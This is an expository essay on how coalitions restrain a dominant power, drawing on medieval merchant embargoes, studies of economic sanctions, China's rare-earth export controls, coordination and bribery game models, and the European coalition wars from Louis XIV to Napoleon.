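Now suppose the merchants have a guild that can announce an embargo, and that all of them obey it. By cheating even one merchant, the city puts its whole income at risk. That income is worth 450 in today's terms, so even if the guild has only a one in 1,000 chance of discovering the abuse, the expected loss is 0.45. This exceeds the 0.1 that the city saves. The embargo makes the city weigh the average merchant's value instead of the last one's, and honesty pays if

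*c* ≤ γ(τ − *c*)

which is the same as δ ≥ *c*/τ. In the example, δ must be at least two thirds. A ruler less patient than that, perhaps because he expects to lose his throne soon, will cheat even if he is certain that an embargo will follow. If the tax were 20%, a δ of one half would be enough, because the ruler would have more to lose. The merchants' leverage therefore requires the ruler to profit from dealing with them and to care about future profits.

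An embargo also deprives the merchants of their own profits, so each is tempted to break it. In the simplest version of the model, nobody does, because everyone expects the city to cheat any merchant who arrives during an embargo. Greif finds this expectation implausible, since a city short of trade has good reason to welcome merchants who come.

With few merchants left, each one matters enough to the city again that the threat of a personal boycott becomes effective. In the example, the city can credibly promise fair treatment to as many as 875 merchants during an embargo. Their trade is worth 984, almost as much as before, so an embargo broken by that many merchants costs the city only about 7 in today's terms. The city could gain 100 by cheating everyone once, so the threat of such an embargo would not deter it. A stronger guild prevents this by punishing members who trade during an embargo.

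In 1280, after repeated abuses, the German merchants in Bruges and most other foreign merchants there moved their business to Aardenburg. Bruges came to terms two years later, but then broke its promises to the Germans while keeping those it had made to the well-organised Italians and Spaniards. The Germans' office in Bruges, called a Kontor, had authority only over merchants in the city, so it could not stop others from coming to trade during an embargo.

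The German towns found a way to discipline one another in 1284, when they shut Bremen's merchants out of every Kontor for refusing to join an embargo on Norway. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges without help from the other foreigners, and this time Bruges kept the agreement that followed. They imposed another embargo in 1358 and threatened any town or merchant that broke it with permanent exclusion from the Hansa, the league of German trading towns. Bruges tried to split them by offering privileges to Cologne, which refused. Some towns outside the league accepted similar offers, but Bruges still settled in 1360.

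The different treatment of Germans and Italians is good evidence for the model, because the same city faced both groups at the same time. It is less clear that the Hansa needed to punish its members. *Coordination, Compensation and the Expansion of Trade* (Harbord and von der Fehr, 2011) shows that a guild could sustain efficient trade by restricting its membership, without any internal enforcement. The towns clearly wanted the power to expel members, but their embargoes might have worked without it.

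An embargo may also win only a promise. The ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese traders in 1340, and Genoa banned trade with the city. Four years later he offered compensation and better treatment, but when the traders returned, they were robbed and many died.

Many rulers helped foreign merchants to organise, letting them hold their own courts and elect their own consuls. Merchants stayed at home if they doubted a ruler's promise of safety, and a ruler whom nobody could punish could not make that promise believable. A strong agent may therefore gain by making itself easier to punish, which would explain why rulers supported merchant guilds even though guilds also gave merchants more bargaining power.

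### How often economic sanctions succeed

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) studied 174 cases of economic sanctions that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases had several targets or phases, so they divided the cases into 204 observations. They judged 70 of these, or 34%, successful.

| Goal of the sanctions | Observations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
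| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| Regime change or democratisation | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a rival's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% |

Sanctions have the lowest success rate when they aim to stop a military adventure, the goal closest to enforcing a norm against aggression. The standard for success is also generous. Hufbauer and colleagues score the outcome and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4 each, then multiply the two scores. A score of 9 counts as a success, even though the sender only partly achieved its goal and sanctions made only a modest contribution.

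Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined an earlier edition of the study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases. He found that force had settled 18 of the 40, eight showed no evidence that the target had made the demanded concessions, six were not economic sanctions, and three were unclear. That left five successes, or 4% of the 115 cases. Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the study, disputed his findings, and Pape answered in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

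Much of the disagreement is about which successes to credit to sanctions. Hufbauer and colleagues count a case as a success if sanctions helped an army to succeed, while Pape asks what sanctions can achieve alone. Pape's question is more useful for a coalition facing an agent it cannot defeat, because the coalition has no superior army to back up its sanctions. However, both counts may understate what threats achieve. A target that would give in to sanctions is better off giving in before they start, and in only 11 of the 204 observations did the sender threaten sanctions without imposing them.

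There is even less evidence about targets stronger than the senders. The sender had the larger economy in all but 16 cases. Its economy was more than ten times the size of the target's in 80% of cases, and more than 100 times in half of them. When the ratio was below ten, sanctions still succeeded about a third of the time, so a large size advantage does not seem essential. But most of those senders were still larger than their targets. If sanctions succeeded in a third of the 16 cases with smaller senders, that would be about five successes, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 60%.

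Smaller senders probably also chose only cases in which they controlled something the target badly needed. Hufbauer and colleagues gave the 1973 Arab oil embargo against the United States a 9, the lowest score that counts as a success. In the 1990s China made France stop selling arms to Taiwan, although China's economy was then a third the size of France's. These cases show that a smaller economy can coerce a larger one, but not how often an ordinary coalition of weaker states would succeed.

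Sanctions do seem to work better when the target depends more on the senders, as Emerson's theory implies. Senders that wanted a major policy change accounted for 34% of the target's trade in the successful cases and 24% in the failures. Senders that sought regime change succeeded 46% of the time against countries they had been on cordial terms with, and 15% of the time against antagonists, which usually had less trade or aid to lose.

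These are simple comparisons, though, and *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"* found that most of the relationships behind the study's policy advice were statistically insignificant. In that reanalysis, cooperation among senders reduced the chance of success only when no international organisation was involved. This fits the guild model, in which merchants who agree to an embargo also need a body to coordinate it.

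### China's control of rare earths

Rare earths are metals that manufacturers use in magnets and other parts for cars, computers and weapons. China controls about 60% of the world's rare earth mining and 90% of the refining, according to International Energy Agency estimates reported by The Wire China. In April 2025 China restricted exports of some of these metals in retaliation for new American tariffs. In October it announced much wider controls. These covered products with even trace Chinese content, according to *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains* (Baskaran, 2025).

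The United States had the larger economy and stronger armed forces, but it could not quickly replace the missing metals. At a meeting in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, China agreed to pause the October controls for a year. In return, the United States lowered tariffs and postponed an expansion of its trade blacklist that would have affected thousands of Chinese companies.

This is stronger evidence of leverage than the American retreat over Greenland, because the two governments openly exchanged one restriction for another. But China was pursuing its own interests in a trade dispute, not enforcing a norm on behalf of others. It also had no coalition to hold together, since one government could cut off the supply by itself, while a guild needs hundreds of merchants to stay away.

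The truce left the April controls in place, and China has used them selectively. In the six months after Busan, Global Trade Alert finds, China shipped more magnets to the world than in the same months of any of the previous four years, but fewer to the United States. Total American imports of rare earths were still nearly 75% below their earlier level in November 2026, according to an analysis by the think tank CSIS, summarised in Newsroom America (2026). A supplier with a near-monopoly can discriminate among its customers, just as the medieval ruler could cheat some merchants and protect others.

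China's leverage has delayed American restrictions without ending them. In June 2026 the United States added more firms to its list of Chinese military companies, and in November it introduced new AI-related export controls. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that China still extended the pause on its October controls that month, but only until 10 January. The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026) gives 27 January as the new date for a separate set of curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony. These short extensions let China bring the controls back within weeks if talks go badly.

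### How the strong agent escapes

The strong agent can escape this kind of pressure by finding another source. Suppose it would lose 1 per month during a shortage, would need 24 months to build a new supply, and has a two-month stockpile. It would then lose 22 under an embargo, enough to deter a violation worth 10. With a 15-month stockpile, it would lose only 9 and would go ahead with the violation. Building the new supply in 11 months, with the original stockpile, would also reduce the loss to 9.

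An embargo, or even the threat of one, also warns the agent to prepare for the next. Taiwan's Prospect Foundation says the American government's stockpiles of rare earths could cover only weeks of defence demand, but argues that China's leverage is already declining as other countries build processing plants. The decline may be slow. Gleason (2026), in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi*, reports that American mines and refineries now produce over three times as much of the two most widely used rare earths as when Trump's second term began, but the country can still meet only 42% of its demand. In five years it is expected to import nearly a quarter of what it needs.

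The side that controls the bottleneck can try to keep substitutes from appearing. In June 2026 China restricted exports to ten American entities, including MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, two of the companies building the American rare-earth supply. Shanghai Metals Market's *China Hits Back* (2026) calls the move largely symbolic for magnet exports but forecasts higher costs and delays for American rare-earth projects. A supplier can also keep its prices too low for a new rival source to be profitable, though it then gives up some of its own profit.

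Governments can often endure a shortage even without a substitute. Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to suffer rather than yield to foreigners, and that unpopular rulers can shift the hardship onto their opponents. The total damage to a country may therefore be a poor measure of the pressure on its rulers.

A strong agent may also take what the others refuse to sell. After the United States, Britain and the Netherlands cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan went to war and seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The agent with 70 units could do the same if its neighbours' fuel comes from wells near the border, because it can defeat all six of them. Force is less useful for obtaining things that people must keep producing willingly. The medieval ruler could seize the goods already in his port, but not next year's cargoes if the merchants stayed away.

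The mechanism fails completely if the agent can produce for itself everything it wants from the others. In Emerson's terms, its dependence on them is then zero, so withholding gives them no power over it, however many join the embargo and however well they keep to it.

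## How coalitions form against a dominant member and how it splits them

The merchants' embargo worked only if most merchants kept to it. The same is true of a war against an agent that the coalition can barely beat, so each potential member has to guess what the others will do before it commits. Suppose it takes all six neighbours to beat the strongest agent. If one neighbour thinks each of the other five is 90% likely to join, independently of the rest, it should put the chance that all five join at only 59%. It may decide that this is too risky and stay at home, and the others may reason the same way, even though all six would have preferred to fight and win.

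Forming a coalition against a dominant member is what economists call a coordination game. Each potential member does best by joining if enough others join, and by staying out otherwise. Joining together and staying out are both equilibria, meaning no one can do better by changing course alone.

### One ruler and two groups

*The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (Weingast 1997) models the problem with a sovereign and two groups of citizens, A and B. The sovereign can respect the rights of both groups, violate those of one, or violate those of both. The groups then decide at the same time whether to resist. Resistance succeeds only if both take part, and a group that resists loses something by doing so, whether or not the resistance succeeds.

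In *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, Cason and Mui (2012) turned the game into an experiment. In their version, a successful violation costs the victim 6 and gives the leader 3, because half of what he seizes is lost. Resisting costs a group 1.

If the leader robs both groups, A and B, a group that gives in loses 6 units and a group that resists alone loses 7, but if both resist, each loses only 1. A group should therefore resist if it thinks the other is more than one-in-six likely to resist. This makes robbing both groups dangerous for the leader, but he can avoid the danger by robbing only A and giving B one of the 3 units he gains.

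| Response when the leader robs A | Change for A | Change for B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | −6 | +1 |
| Only A resists | −7 | +1 |
| Only B resists | −6 | 0 |
| Both resist | −1 | −1 |

B does better by giving in, whatever A does. A can foresee this and gives in too, since resisting alone would only add to its losses. The leader keeps 2 units, and nobody can gain by acting differently, although A loses twice as much as the other two gain. The leader succeeds only because A and B are divided, since they could stop him every time if they acted together.

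Weingast's solution relies on the game being repeated. Suppose both groups expect that if either ever fails to resist a violation, the leader will rob both of them from then on and neither will resist. B then gives up 2 units now by helping A, since it ends with −1 instead of +1, but it saves 6 in every later period. If δ is again the value of a unit next period compared with one now, helping pays when

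6 × δ/(1 − δ) > 2

which means that δ must be above one quarter. B does not need to be very patient to defend A's rights.

However, repetition also allows the leader to rob A forever while B takes its share. The outcome depends on what the groups expect of each other. Weingast therefore stresses constitutions and pacts, which can specify in advance which acts all citizens should resist.

### Why the type of violation matters more than its size

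Some rules are much easier to agree on than others. In *Why norms are categorical*, Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) ask why states have a norm against chemical weapons but none against killing more than a certain number of civilians, even though the deaths are presumably what people care about.

Suppose a norm calls for sanctions on any government that kills more than 1% of its civilians. France and the United States each make their own estimate, with some error, and neither wants to impose sanctions alone. If the American estimate comes out just above 1%, the French one is about as likely to fall below 1% as above it, so the Americans put the chance of French sanctions at about 50%. If they need better odds than that, they don't impose sanctions.

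The French can work this out, so they hold back at slightly higher estimates too. The Americans respond by raising their own threshold, and this continues until neither country imposes sanctions at any number of deaths. If both are willing to act on odds below 50%, their thresholds fall instead, until they impose sanctions regardless of the number.

In one of the paper's examples, each country gets 4 if both impose sanctions and 0 if it imposes them alone. A country that does nothing gets 4 if the other also does nothing and 2 if the other imposes sanctions. If there is a 50% chance that the other will impose sanctions, joining in is worth 2 on average and doing nothing is worth 3. A country should therefore impose sanctions only if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is greater than two thirds.

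Suppose the norm forbids chemical weapons, and each country tests for residues. If a government has used such weapons in 20% of cases and each test is wrong 5% of the time, a country with a positive result can be 79% sure that the other's test was also positive. A country with a negative result can be only about 6% sure of this. The norm can therefore hold for any pair of countries whose required confidence lies between 6% and 79%. No test result leaves a country close to 50%, so the norm does not unravel.

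The result has exceptions. Witnesses can enforce a limit on size if they observe the violation without error, commit themselves in advance, or each want to punish regardless of what the others do. They may also be able to enforce one when size can take only a few values. With 10 possible values and errors of at most one step, a limit can hold if the required odds lie between one third and two thirds. With 20 values and errors of at most two steps, the range narrows to 40% to 60%.

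A coalition should therefore find it easier to enforce a ban on taking any territory by force than a ban on taking too much. The strict ban also covers small slices, like those in Fearon's model, as long as each clearly violates it. Caps on growth are harder to enforce, since members with different estimates of an agent's size may each doubt that the others will act. A single inspector who publishes one figure could help, because members would not have to guess what the others had seen.

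A clear rule does not guarantee a response. After a sarin attack near Damascus in August 2013, the British parliament voted against military action, and the United States settled for Syria's agreement to surrender its chemical weapons. The model explains why states can coordinate on such a rule, but it assumes they are willing to punish together.

### Buying off a member

When a coalition starts to form, the strongest agent can pay a member to leave. In Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2004), *Kleptocracy and Divide-and-Rule*, a ruler who enriches himself at the country's expense can be removed only if the groups he exploits cooperate. If one group proposes to remove him, he taxes it punitively and gives the proceeds to the group whose agreement it needs. The second group then refuses, and because the first can foresee this, it never makes the proposal.

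The ruler may therefore never have to pay the bribe. An observer would see no revolt and no payments, and might conclude that the ruler was popular or that his subjects were helpless. In the model, this kind of rule is more likely when the ruler has income from foreign aid or natural resources to buy off opponents with, and when his opponents care little about the future. The economists cite Mobutu Sese Seko, who ruled the Congo for over thirty years, as a leader who used these tactics.

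A dominant agent can protect a large gain with a very small bribe. Suppose the agent with 40 units demands 3 from each of its six neighbours, or 18 in all. Five neighbours can beat it, so it gets nothing if five or more resist and all 18 if fewer do. A neighbour loses 1 by resisting.

Five neighbours resist and the sixth stays out. Each of the five loses only the 1 it spends on resisting. If one of them drops out, the coalition fails and that neighbour loses 3 instead of 1. It will therefore leave for any bribe above 2, and the agent secures 18 by bribing a single neighbour. More generally, the bribe must exceed the member's loss from the violation minus what it spends on resisting, so members that spend more on resisting will leave for smaller bribes.

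The coalition can make its members harder to bribe by punishing defectors, as the Hansa did. A penalty of 10 raises the necessary bribe to just over 12, which the agent would still pay to secure 18. But if the sixth neighbour also joins, the agent has to bribe two members, which would take more than 18. A spare member and a penalty together can protect a coalition that the penalty alone cannot, provided that members would still punish defectors after the coalition had failed.

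Without such a penalty, the agent may not need to spend even 2. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows how conditional offers can control a committee at almost no cost, and the same method works here. The agent promises each neighbour a token payment for staying out, and slightly more than 2 if that neighbour's absence is decisive. Staying out is then each neighbour's best choice whatever the others do. All six stay out, so no single absence is decisive, and the agent pays only the tokens.

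These promises work only if the neighbours believe them. Once the coalition has collapsed, the agent has little reason to pay, and the neighbours may be unable to punish it if it doesn't. A very strong agent may therefore have to pay in advance, which makes bribery more expensive.

### Punishing the first to resist

In the repeated game, the leader can also turn on any beneficiary that helps a victim. If B resists on A's behalf, the leader robs B next and offers A the share that B used to get. B will risk this only if it expects A to do the same for B. Even a beneficiary that dislikes seeing others robbed may decide not to resist.

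Cason and Mui tested this with students at universities in the United States and Australia. One person in each group of three played the leader and the other two were potential victims, though the instructions used neutral words. Groups changed every round in some sessions and stayed together in others for eight rounds, for 50 rounds, or until a die roll ended the game.

In the first ten rounds, joint resistance defeated 69% of leaders' attempts to rob both subordinates. Leaders soon learned to divide their subordinates, and after that 95.5% of violations had a single victim. When groups changed every round and the subordinates could not communicate, leaders committed violations 92.5% of the time in the later rounds. The rate fell to 80% in groups that stayed together for eight rounds and to 67% in those that lasted 50.

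Leaders did punish beneficiaries who resisted. In nine of the eight-round games where violations persisted, only the beneficiary resisted in the first round, and the leader then targeted that person in eight of those nine. When both subordinates had resisted, the leader targeted the beneficiary in ten of 13 games.

In another version, the experimenters shuffled the subordinates' labels each round, so the leader could not tell who had resisted. Beneficiaries then resisted 30% of the time, up from 13%, and joint resistance rose from 8% to 25%. The payoffs were the same, so fear of being singled out seems to have deterred many people who would otherwise have helped.

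Private messages also helped. Before deciding, each subordinate could send the other a non-binding message, hidden from the leader, saying whether they intended to resist. The violation rate fell to 75% even when the groups changed every round, and below 45% in groups that stayed together for 50 rounds. The beneficiary's message mattered most. Joint resistance almost never happened unless the beneficiary had offered to resist, but happened between 48% and 70% of the time when both subordinates had.

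Leaders can also exploit messages they can read. In an earlier experiment with one-shot games, Cason and Mui found that communication raised the share of rounds without a violation from 7% to between 25% and 37%, but leaders who saw the messages used them to choose their victims. A coalition that organises in public may therefore show the strong agent whom to attack first.

The students made decisions alone, whereas decisions by states or companies usually involve several people. When Cason and Mui later had groups make every decision, the rates of resistance and violation were the same. The larger weakness of these experiments is that subjects could lose only part of a modest payment, while a real resister may lose far more.

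### Joining for a share of the spoils

The beneficiary in these games only has to stand aside, but the strongest agent may also recruit accomplices by offering them part of what it takes. International relations scholars call it balancing when a state joins others against a dangerous power, and bandwagoning when it joins that power.

Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argues that earlier scholars treated balancing against a strong state and bandwagoning with it as two ways of seeking safety. In his view, states usually balance to protect what they have and bandwagon to get something they want. A state can therefore side with an aggressor that does not threaten it. Schweller compares this to buck-passing, in which a state leaves others to resist a threat. Here the state leaves the aggressor to do most of the conquering and takes a share of the gains.

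The agreement between Germany and the Soviet Union in August 1939 fits this description. The Soviet Union received eastern Poland and a free hand in several neighbouring countries, and Germany could invade Poland without fighting the Soviet army. Stalin may also have wanted safety, since the agreement gave him more time to prepare and more territory between himself and Hitler. The bargain was still dangerous, because Germany attacked the Soviet Union less than two years later. Napoleon also divided his enemies by making separate peaces with them.

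Such bargains are a problem for the majority threshold, because fear of a predominant partner does not stop a state from joining that partner's earlier conquests. A state may also take its share of the gains now if it expects others to stop the aggressor later.

Schweller was responding to Stephen Walt, who had concluded that states usually balance and rarely bandwagon. In Walt's theory, the threat a state poses depends on its total power, how near it is, how well it can attack and how aggressive its intentions seem. A strong agent that looks harmless may therefore face no coalition, even if a weaker but more aggressive one does. Walt also tested whether military and economic aid could buy allies, mainly in the Middle East during the Cold War, and found little evidence that it could. This is a reason to doubt that bribes work as easily among states as in the models. But aid differs from a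 share of conquered land, and Schweller argues that Walt overlooked opportunists by defining bandwagoning as giving in to threats.

Other scholars look at who within a state makes the decision. Deborah Larson argues that siding with a great power can help a weak government stay in office by ending foreign support for its rivals or providing money. If so, the strong agent only has to compensate the rulers, who may bear little of the country's loss. Walt's theory also predicts that weak states will often bandwagon, so examples of weak governments doing so do not settle which explanation is right.

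### Small groups that restrain the powerful

Despite these ways to divide a coalition, many small societies keep ambitious members in check. In *Egalitarian Behavior and Reverse Dominance Hierarchy*, the anthropologist Christopher Boehm (1993) surveyed reports on 48 of them, including many bands of foragers. When someone tried to give orders or take more than their share, the others criticised or mocked them, ignored their instructions, or moved away. In extreme cases they killed the offender. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to dominate them.

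Richard Lee, who lived among the !Kung of the Kalahari, recorded one such killing. A man named /Twi had killed several people, and members of the community ambushed and wounded him. The men then shot him with poisoned arrows until, Lee's informants said, he looked like a porcupine. After he died, both men and women stabbed his body with spears. Because everyone took part, his relatives could not single out one killer for revenge. The shuffled labels in Cason and Mui's experiment served the same purpose.

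David Erdal and Andrew Whiten replied to Boehm in 1994 that equality does not always require a coalition. If each person resists domination and watches that nobody takes too much, the result may look like collective enforcement even though everyone acts separately. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki (2022) question how typical egalitarian bands were of early humans, noting that some foragers had large settlements and marked inequality. Communities with rich fisheries on the Pacific coast of North America, for example, had hereditary nobles and slaves.

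The survey also concentrates on societies that anthropologists already considered egalitarian, so it shows how people restrain would-be rulers but not how often they succeed. Even the most feared hunter in a band was far weaker than the others combined, because they had the same weapons. Boehm's cases are therefore evidence about an agent that a full coalition can defeat, like the one with 40 units, but offer little evidence about one with 70.

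Economists have studied unequal strength more directly in public goods games, where each player can keep tokens or put them into a common pot. In a typical version with four players, each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so the contributor loses 0.6 while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Players can then pay to reduce one another's earnings, and they often do this to punish people who contribute little.

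In *Asymmetric Enforcement of Cooperation in a Social Dilemma*, Nikiforakis, Normann and Wallace (2010) gave some players more effective punishments than others. Unequal groups cooperated about as well as equal groups with the same average effectiveness. The stronger players punished more and earned more, but in this setting they contributed about as much as the weaker ones, even though they were harder to punish in return.

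Przepiorka and Diekmann (2013), in *Individual heterogeneity and costly punishment*, designed a game in which one punisher is enough. Each witness would like somebody else to pay the cost, which makes the situation a volunteer's dilemma. If *n* identical witnesses each gain *u* from the punishment and the punisher pays *k*, then in the symmetric equilibrium each acts with probability

1 − (*k*/*u*)^(1/(*n* − 1))

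When *k* is 1 and *u* is 4, three witnesses each act half the time, and the chance that nobody acts is 12.5%. With six witnesses, that chance rises to 19%, so adding potential punishers can make punishment less likely.

Unequal strength helped to solve this problem. When one player lost less by punishing than the others did, people tended to leave the job to that player, and enforcement became more effective and less wasteful. But a group that relies on its strongest member to enforce the rules loses its usual enforcer when that member breaks them. The weaker members then have to act together, perhaps for the first time.

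The games also make punishment easier than it would be against a dominant agent. The experimenter deducts the money however strong the target is, so no player can block a punishment or take over the pot. A strong player pays less to punish others but still has to accept any punishment they impose in return.

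## The coalition wars from Louis XIV to Napoleon

A powerful state, unlike a player in these experiments, can fight off punishment. France beat or outlasted one coalition after another between 1672 and 1815, first under Louis XIV and later under its revolutionary governments and Napoleon. Its opponents cared more about their own interests than about a general rule against conquest. Prussia and Austria, for example, each took a share of Poland in the 1790s while they were at war with France. The norm they came closest to enforcing was that no state should grow large enough to dominate Europe.

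### Louis XIV divides his enemies

Before Louis invaded the Dutch Republic in 1672, he isolated it by paying Charles II of England for an alliance and recruiting the German bishoprics of Münster and Cologne. The Dutch flooded their own land to stop the French army. By the end of 1674, England, Münster and Cologne had made peace, and Spain, Brandenburg, Denmark and the Holy Roman Emperor, who was also the Habsburg ruler of Austria, were fighting on the Dutch side.

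The two sides were close in size. The French army peaked at about 253,000 men and its opponents' armies totaled about 267,000, though these figures mix peaks with yearly averages. France's remaining allies could have made up the difference. The University of Oregon's *Approximate Size of European Armies, 1475-1705*, which reproduces estimates by the historian Geoffrey Parker, gives France only 120,000 men in 1675 and the Dutch and Spanish a combined 180,000.

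Louis ended the war by settling with his enemies one at a time. In August 1678, at Nijmegen, he gave the Dutch back the territory they had lost. Four days later Dutch and Spanish troops were still fighting together to save the Spanish-held town of Mons, but Spain could not go on for long without the Dutch. It gave up Franche-Comté and a string of towns in Flanders and Hainaut, so France, which had started the war, ended it with more territory. Brandenburg held out into 1679 but had to return almost everything it had conquered from Sweden, France's ally.

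The next coalition did better because it stayed together longer. In the Nine Years' War of 1688–97, France faced the Dutch Republic, England, Spain, the Emperor and Savoy, a duchy in the western Alps. William of Orange, who led the Dutch, had also become king of England, so the two main naval powers had one commander. The allies had about 406,000 men and 184 large warships, against France's 362,000 men and 119 warships. If any of the larger members had left, France would have had the bigger army.

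Louis split Savoy from the coalition in 1696 by returning its lost lands and adding the fortress of Pinerolo. But by then the war had exhausted both sides. A famine in 1693–94 had killed at least 700,000 people in France, and the English government had founded the Bank of England to borrow £1.2 million for the war. In the peace of Ryswick, Louis returned Luxembourg to Spain, several Rhine fortresses to the Empire and Lorraine to its duke, but he kept Strasbourg, which he had seized in 1681. The coalition had made him give back part of his gains without destroying his army.

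### Why Britain left the last coalition

Charles II of Spain died without children in 1700 and left his whole empire to Louis's grandson Philip. England, the Dutch and the Emperor formed a new alliance in 1701, and Portugal and Savoy joined in 1703. They came to support the Emperor's younger son, Archduke Charles, for the Spanish throne.

By 1709 the allies had won several major battles and Louis was ready to concede a great deal. The allies demanded that he also help remove his grandson Philip from Spain within two months, by force if necessary. If Philip refused to leave, they could resume the war against France after it had handed over its fortresses. Louis rejected the terms and the war continued. Like the threats discussed earlier, the demand gave France too little assurance that complying would bring it peace.

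In April 1711 Emperor Joseph, Charles's elder brother, died, and Charles inherited Austria. If the allies won him Spain as well, he would rule both Habsburg empires, including much of Italy and most of the Americas. Britain had gone to war to stop one family from combining Spain with France, and it did not want to combine Spain with Austria instead. This is probably the closest real case to the Niou–Ordeshook model's rule that no state will help a partner become predominant.

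Britain also left because the Tory ministers who took office in 1710 thought the war too expensive. They had opened secret contacts with France before Joseph died, and in May 1712 they ordered the British commander not to take part in any siege or battle. The French defeated the remaining allies at Denain two months later. The alliance treaty of 1701 had forbidden separate negotiations, but Britain's partners had no way to punish Britain for breaking it.

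The treaties signed at Utrecht in 1713 divided the inheritance. Philip kept Spain and its colonies but gave up his claim to the French throne. In their treaty, Britain and Spain justified this by the need for "an equal balance of power", which they called the best foundation for lasting friendship. Britain gained Gibraltar and Minorca. Charles, now emperor, fought on until 1714 and received the Spanish Netherlands, Milan, Naples and Sardinia.

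### Why the early coalitions against revolutionary France broke up

France declared war on Austria in April 1792, and Prussia joined Austria under an alliance made two months earlier. The following year France also went to war with Britain, Spain and the Dutch. Schneid (2011), in *The French Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars*, notes that by March 1793 France's enemies included nearly every European power except Russia.

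France responded by conscripting men on a scale its enemies did not match. Its army grew from 220,000 men in 1792 to 750,000 at the end of 1793. At full wartime strength, Austria could field 497,000 men and Prussia 195,000, a combined 692,000, but they never sent nearly that many against France. According to Schneid, the allies failed to coordinate their campaigns in 1793–94, and Russian expansion in Poland drew Prussia's attention east.

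In 1795 France made peace with Prussia and Spain. The settlement neutralised northern Germany, which suited Prussia, and abandoned the Dutch to France. Spain joined the French side in 1796, when its chief minister saw a chance to recover ground overseas against Britain. Napoleon, then a young general, defeated the Austrians in Italy and advanced to within 120 miles of Vienna. In October 1797 Austria accepted the loss of Belgium and Lombardy, and France compensated it with Venice, which had been neutral in the war.

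The later coalitions had similar difficulties. The table covers the five great powers of the period and leaves out smaller members such as Sweden, Portugal and Naples.

| Coalition | Great powers fighting France | Great powers not fighting France | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 1792–97 | Austria, Prussia, Britain from 1793 | Russia, and Prussia after 1795 | Prussia and then Austria made peace |
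| Second, 1798–1802 | Austria, Russia, Britain | Prussia | Russia withdrew in 1799, Austria made peace in 1801 and Britain in 1802 |
| Third, 1805 | Austria, Russia, Britain | Prussia | Austria made peace after defeats at Ulm and Austerlitz |
| Fourth, 1806–07 | Prussia, Russia, Britain | Austria | Russia and Prussia made peace at Tilsit |
| Fifth, 1809 | Austria, Britain | Prussia, Russia | Austria made peace after defeat at Wagram |
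| Sixth, 1813–14 | Russia, Britain, Prussia from March 1813, Austria from August 1813 | None | Napoleon abdicated |

Before August 1813, France never had to fight all four of the other great powers at once. Some were missing because the allies had quarreled. In 1799, for example, Russian and Austrian troops reconquered much of Italy, but disputes between the two governments then led Russia to withdraw. Schneid writes that the powers often settled what each wanted from a victory before they had any prospect of winning.

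Prussia's conduct in 1805 shows how much a state could lose by waiting to join a coalition. On 3 November it promised Russia that it would offer to mediate and would join the war if Napoleon refused its terms. Napoleon had already captured most of an Austrian army at Ulm before the Russians could reach it. Prussia's envoy had still not delivered the terms when Napoleon beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz on 2 December. Prussia then accepted an alliance with France and took Hanover, a German state that belonged to the British king. When Prussia went to war with France ten months later, Austria was no longer fighting and the Russian army was still far away. Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena and Auerstedt on 14 October 1806.

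Prussia had become the next victim, like some of the beneficiaries in the experiments on divided subordinates. It lost about half its territory at Tilsit in 1807, and in 1808 it had to promise France 140 million francs and limit its army to 42,000 men. Napoleon was now enforcing a cap on a rival's strength, as a coalition might try to do against a rising state.

Napoleon also rewarded those who joined him. Bavaria received the Tyrol from Austria, and the Bavarian ruler became a king. When Austria went to war with France again in 1809, Russia sent an army into Austrian Poland as France's ally. In 1812 both Austria and Prussia sent troops to help Napoleon invade Russia.

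### British money

Britain had a small army, but it could pay for larger ones. Whiteneck (2001), in *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing*, puts Britain's subsidies to allies at £9.5 million in 1793–1802 and £23.25 million in 1803–12. In the treaties of Reichenbach in June 1813, Britain promised Prussia £666,666 for an army of 80,000 men and Russia £1,333,334 for 160,000, or a little over £8 a soldier in each case.

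Britain paid subsidies to keep allies in the coalition, the opposite of a dominant state bribing them to leave. But the money couldn't protect an ally from a French army. Austria took British subsidies in 1805 and 1809 and lost both wars within months.

Even after Napoleon defeated the continental powers, Britain could finance another war against him because he could not reach it. Napoleon Guide's *Napoleonic Fleet Sizes* lists 113 British ships of the line, the largest class of warship, in 1808–09, against about 45 in the combined French and Spanish fleets. Napoleon instead tried to ruin British trade by closing European ports to it. Enforcing this blockade contributed to his invasion of Spain in 1808, which tied down French troops for six years, and to his break with Russia.

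### Avoiding Napoleon

Napoleon lost most of his army in Russia in 1812. Prussia changed sides in March 1813, but Napoleon quickly raised new troops, and in May he beat the Russians and Prussians at Lützen and Bautzen. Both sides then agreed to a truce that lasted until August. Napoleon wanted time to rebuild his cavalry, and his enemies wanted time to recruit Austria.

Austria promised to join the coalition if Napoleon refused its peace terms. He refused, and Austria declared war on 12 August. The coalition now had about 512,000 men in its field armies, and Napoleon had 443,000, including his German, Italian and Polish allies. Russia, Prussia and Austria each supplied more than the difference of about 69,000, so the coalition would have lost its majority if any one of them had left. All three were essential in the sense used in the Niou–Ordeshook model.

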